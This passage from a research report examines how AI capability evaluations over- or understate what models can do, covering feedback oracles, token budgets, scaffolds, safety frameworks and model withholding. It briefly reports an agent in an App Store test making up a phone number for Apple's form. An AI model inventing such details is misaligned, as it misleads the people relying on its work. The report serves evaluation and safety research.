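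Safety research could fall behind even if agents help both fields with the same kinds of task. Suppose agents make work that has a score ten times faster and don't affect the rest. If *q* is the share of a field's work that has a score, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *q*) + *q*/10)

Suppose AI agents make research ten times as fast wherever the results can be scored automatically. If 80 percent of capabilities research can be scored this way, the field as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. If only 30 percent of safety research can, that field becomes about 1.4 times as fast. These shares are invented, but they show how work that can't be scored automatically limits a field's overall speed, however fast the rest becomes.

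The 80 percent figure may be too high, which would weaken this concern. Capabilities researchers also have to decide which problems to work on and whether a result is real, and no program can make those decisions for them. TasteVal tests only the part of this work that comes after someone has chosen the problem. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents did all the engineering for two research papers but could not turn it into convincing research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which summarises that study, calls the findings tentative. If capabilities research has many such bottlenecks, its lead over safety research will be smaller.

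The share of safety work that can be scored, 30 percent in the example, can also rise. Benchmarks for deception and sycophancy gave Chen and colleagues' agents scores to improve, and Petri did the same for behaviour over several turns of conversation. If better tests raised that share to 60 percent, the speed-up would grow from 1.4 to about 2.2. Anthropic presents automated alignment research as a way for safety work to keep pace with AI systems that help build their successors. Agents are also cheap enough that a company could use many more of them on safety than it has human researchers.

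This answer depends on the quality of the tests. A capabilities researcher who trusts a misleading benchmark will probably find out when the model disappoints its users, but a misleading safety benchmark could go unnoticed until a model does something harmful. Improving scores on such a benchmark faster would only make people wrongly confident sooner. New kinds of failure also have no benchmark at first, so agents have no score to improve until someone notices the problem and builds a test.

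Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on it is harder to get. Their agents could try over a hundred methods because each method needed only half an hour of training and some quick tests. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Each search was limited to 48 hours, so an agent could test only one fix for a failure that took two days to appear.

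## What capability evaluations of bare models miss

Developers and governments test what AI systems can do to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Many of these capability evaluations use a bare model, one with few or none of the tools, oracles and repeated attempts that a real user could add. The results can overstate or understate what the model can do.

The weak model described earlier succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts. A test that allows one attempt would give it a score of 2 percent, but a user with a reliable oracle and 100 attempts would succeed 87 percent of the time, so the test understates the danger from that user. If the test instead allows 100 attempts and includes a reliable oracle, the model scores 87 percent. That overstates what a user without an oracle can do, because picking one of the 100 answers at random would still give a correct answer only 2 percent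 of the time. To choose the right test, an evaluator has to know which oracles are available outside it. CRSBench, for example, gave its agents a type of crash detector that any attacker can download.

### Six models with and without feedback

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model ran each task five times with feedback on correctness and five times without, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs. In each run, the model could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and submit up to 999 answers.

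With feedback, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. (On HealthBench, which grades replies to medical questions, the model was told how many points it had scored.) Without feedback, it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved". In both cases, the model was then prompted to refine its answer or try something different. A run also ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

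The table shows how many percentage points the success rate gained after the first submission.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Model could run code | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | No | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Yes | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Yes | 8.4 | 12.4 |
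| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | Yes | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | No | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The gains were also somewhat larger with feedback on the other three benchmarks, but chance could explain those differences. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect there.

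Some of the benefit on SWE-Bench Pro may come from the overly strict tests that OpenAI's audit found there. When a working repair fails such a test, a model that is told about the failure can keep changing the repair until it happens to pass.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run without feedback as a success if any of its submissions was correct, so these runs still relied on an oracle to pick out the right answer. A user without an oracle would have to choose among the submissions. When the researchers counted only a run's first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept a correct repair once they had it.

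Humanity's Last Exam provides the clearest example of a score that overstates what users can do with a model. Someone with a new expert question has no answer key, so they can't tell the model whether its answers are correct or be sure of picking the best one. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where a checker already exists, as it does for running code and formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. They also removed the exam's multiple-choice questions, because an agent allowed many submissions could have found the right option by guessing.

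False passes explain very little of the gain. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model, but it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models.

### Agents that can check their own work

An agent that can test its own work should need less outside feedback, and the results partly support this. Feedback added 2.2 to 4.0 points to the gain from resubmitting on the three benchmarks where models could run code, and 15.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where they had no tools. An agent repairing a program can run the project's existing tests or write new ones, so it has a rough oracle before it submits anything.

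HealthBench doesn't fit this explanation. Models had no tools there either, but feedback added only 3.0 points. The feedback may have helped so little because it gave a total score without showing which of the doctors' criteria the reply had missed. The benchmarks also differ in subject and format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tools. A better test would give models the same questions with and without tools, and with and without feedback.

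Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the model searching. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, successful runs with feedback took slightly more submissions on average than successful runs without it. They would have taken fewer if feedback had just led models to the answer sooner. More likely, models without feedback settled on a wrong answer, while models told they were wrong tried something else.

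Newer models gained less from feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, as one would expect if they were getting better at testing their own repairs. The other four benchmarks showed no clear trend, so this is weak evidence that agents are coming to need outside checks less.

The study also included results from 71 separate hacking tasks and from The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier. AISI always told the model whether it had succeeded in these tests, so the results can't show how much that information helped. It may not have helped much, because an attacker can often see for itself whether an attack worked.

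### Token budgets and time horizons

A test can also understate a model's abilities by stopping too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' estimated time horizon on security tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time.

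The larger budget also made progress look faster. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At that ratio, a horizon that appears to double every five months with the small budget would double about every three months with the large one.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens used in a successful run, on 78 of its own security tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the two rose roughly in line. No model completed The Last Ones, which takes a human expert 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 2.5 million would have recorded a failure for every model, whether or not it had the skill.

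The security tests gave feedback on success, so the 14-hour figure describes models with both a large budget and an oracle. AISI also notes that human working time is an imperfect guide to difficulty, and that it has tested the relationship only in security and software.

A larger token budget helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the highest token limit that published tests usually allow with scores at their own, much higher limit. The extra tokens added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 11.7 on FrontierMath, but only 1.3 on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual limits were already in the millions.

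Raising HealthBench's token limit from the usual 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. All six models had stopped improving before they reached the usual limit. AISI attributes plateaus like this to weak or absent feedback, since an agent that can't check its work has no good way to use more tokens. But the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or noise in the grading may have hidden small improvements.

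The flat curve also applies only to longer runs. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs, the share of HealthBench tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50.1 to 78.4 percent. The models could produce better answers but needed an oracle, in this case a grader, to pick them out, so the flat curve alone doesn't show that the models had reached their limit.

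### The choice of scaffold

The scaffold can change the score as much as the budget does. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The simplest scaffold had the model alternate between thinking and acting. Another had the model write a complete plan before starting, and a third also had it review its progress.

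On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, excluding runs affected by a software fault. The gap was 14 points when those runs counted as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus gained the most of the three Claude models on the harder questions. Evaluators therefore can't assume that this source of error will disappear as models improve. The simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

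### What developers' frameworks require

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond to them. California's SB 53 now requires them to do so. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion covers elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI scored 90 percent for describing several methods in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 percent, and five companies scored zero because they showed no sign of matching their methods to what an attacker could do. Another criterion covers whether a company considers how later additions,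 such as a better scaffold, could make a model more capable. No company scored above 50 percent on it, and seven scored 10 percent or less. The scores rate what companies had written rather than what they did, and some of the frameworks have changed since.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and methods keep improving. As a safety margin, it also sometimes treats a model as dangerous when OpenAI can't rule the danger out. Its highest level of cyber risk concerns "a tool-augmented model". But the framework's rules for assessing risk don't set a number of attempts, a token budget or a standard scaffold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that an earlier OpenAI policy also left out the details of its capability tests.

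OpenAI applied this kind of caution in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. It based this on expert assessments as well as its own tests. The same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its safety rules.

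Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It recommends instead that developers make a strong overall argument that their systems are safe. The thresholds cover much more than what a bare model can do. One is whether a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, could use the model to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Such a team could add tools and make repeated attempts.

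This flexibility is defensible because a fixed test can soon become outdated. AISI previously tracked security skills with 2.5 million tokens per task, and now considers that far too few. But if a developer neither fixes the conditions in advance nor publishes them afterwards, outsiders can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

### Reporting a curve instead of a score

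McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at a range of budgets and reporting performance as a curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound. They also drew separate curves for runs with and without feedback, so readers can use the one that matches the oracle available in practice. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model complete harder tasks.

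AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550 per model. But each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so each further gain costs twice as much as the last. AISI hopes to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones, which shows how such a prediction could go wrong.

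An evaluator also has to decide when to stop a run. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on this research, proposes measuring the cost per success, the ratio used earlier in this report to compare weak and strong models. Each success is expensive when the budget per run is very small, because hardly any runs succeed, and also when it is very large, because much of the money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The cost per success is lowest somewhere in between, and AISI and Irregular suggest using that point to choose a budget.

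### Tests in the real world

Plotting scores against budget doesn't help if the task itself is unrealistic. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do for reasons unrelated to budget. A task precise enough for a program to grade is also precise enough for developers to train on, which can inflate scores. A capable agent may also fail because of an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA.

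They propose giving agents a few long, real tasks, letting people help with incidental obstacles, and studying the full record of what the agents did. In their first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help five times, four of them unavoidable because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because it couldn't find login details it had been given.

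The record showed problems that a pass or fail result would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so the real-world check was a lenient oracle.

The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review. People also spent about eight hours on the set-up, and an expert had to read the records. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a single run can't rank models or show how often an agent would succeed. Still, a single success shows that a task is possible, which may be enough for an early warning.

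### Reporting the conditions of a test

The easiest proposal to carry out is to publish how each test worked. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 research papers, company announcements, public rankings and other sources on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 69 percent gave no token limit, and 46 percent didn't say how many answers a model could submit.

Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined research that tests language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4 percent of the full papers gave the date of the test. Of those that tested reasoning models, only 21.2 percent reported whether reasoning was switched on. An estimated 52.5 percent of the abstracts still drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

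The study proposes a 13-item checklist for authors, which journals and funders would enforce. Filling it in would take little time, but wouldn't make a weak test stronger. Even if a paper accurately reported that a model had one attempt and no tools, readers still wouldn't know what the model could do with more attempts or with tools.

### Restricting access to a single model

If testing a bare model understates what people can do with it, the same is true of rival models. This matters when a company decides to withhold a powerful model, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview.

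The argument against relying on such restrictions is that usually no one can control the oracle. Crash detectors, compilers and proof checkers are free, and people can download open models and run them as often as they like. With a reliable oracle, extra attempts can make up for much of a model's weakness, as they did for the four models compared on SWE-bench Verified. Withholding one model then removes only a small part of the capability, and also keeps the model from people who would use it to repair software.

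Costs are also falling quickly. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year. The estimates vary enormously with the method, but even a much slower fall would soon let most attackers afford large token budgets.

The case for restriction is that using more tokens can sometimes make up for less training, but only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla compared models by how much computation had gone into training them. On a set of hard science questions, models with a tenth of the training needed about 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. But the gains from extra tokens eventually stopped, and the models with more training scored higher at every token budget.

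These figures come from ordinary benchmarks and don't measure how far a search with an oracle can close the gap. The security tests are more relevant, and the gap often remained in those tests. On ExploitBench, the other models of the time did not catch up with Mythos Preview even with a free and reliable oracle, because they rarely or never produced a full exploit for the oracle to confirm.

Restricting access can also be worthwhile when it only delays attackers. Defenders can use a few months with the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. The benefit depends on how fast defenders work, and so far Anthropic knows of patches for only a small share of the vulnerabilities it has disclosed.

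A better model's higher success rate per attempt matters more where checking is slow, as in biology, or where one mistake can end the search, as in a network intrusion. Withholding that model should therefore make more difference there. The evidence for this is thin, because the novice trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models and the simulated networks had no active defenders.

A company can also restrict access for only some people. Under Anthropic's policy on biological and chemical weapons, filters block dangerous requests from most users, but trusted users can get exemptions.

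To judge what a restriction would achieve, an evaluator should compare the restricted model with the best model already available to anyone, giving both the same oracle, scaffold and money. Testing only the restricted model can show that it is dangerous, but not how much danger would remain if it were withheld.
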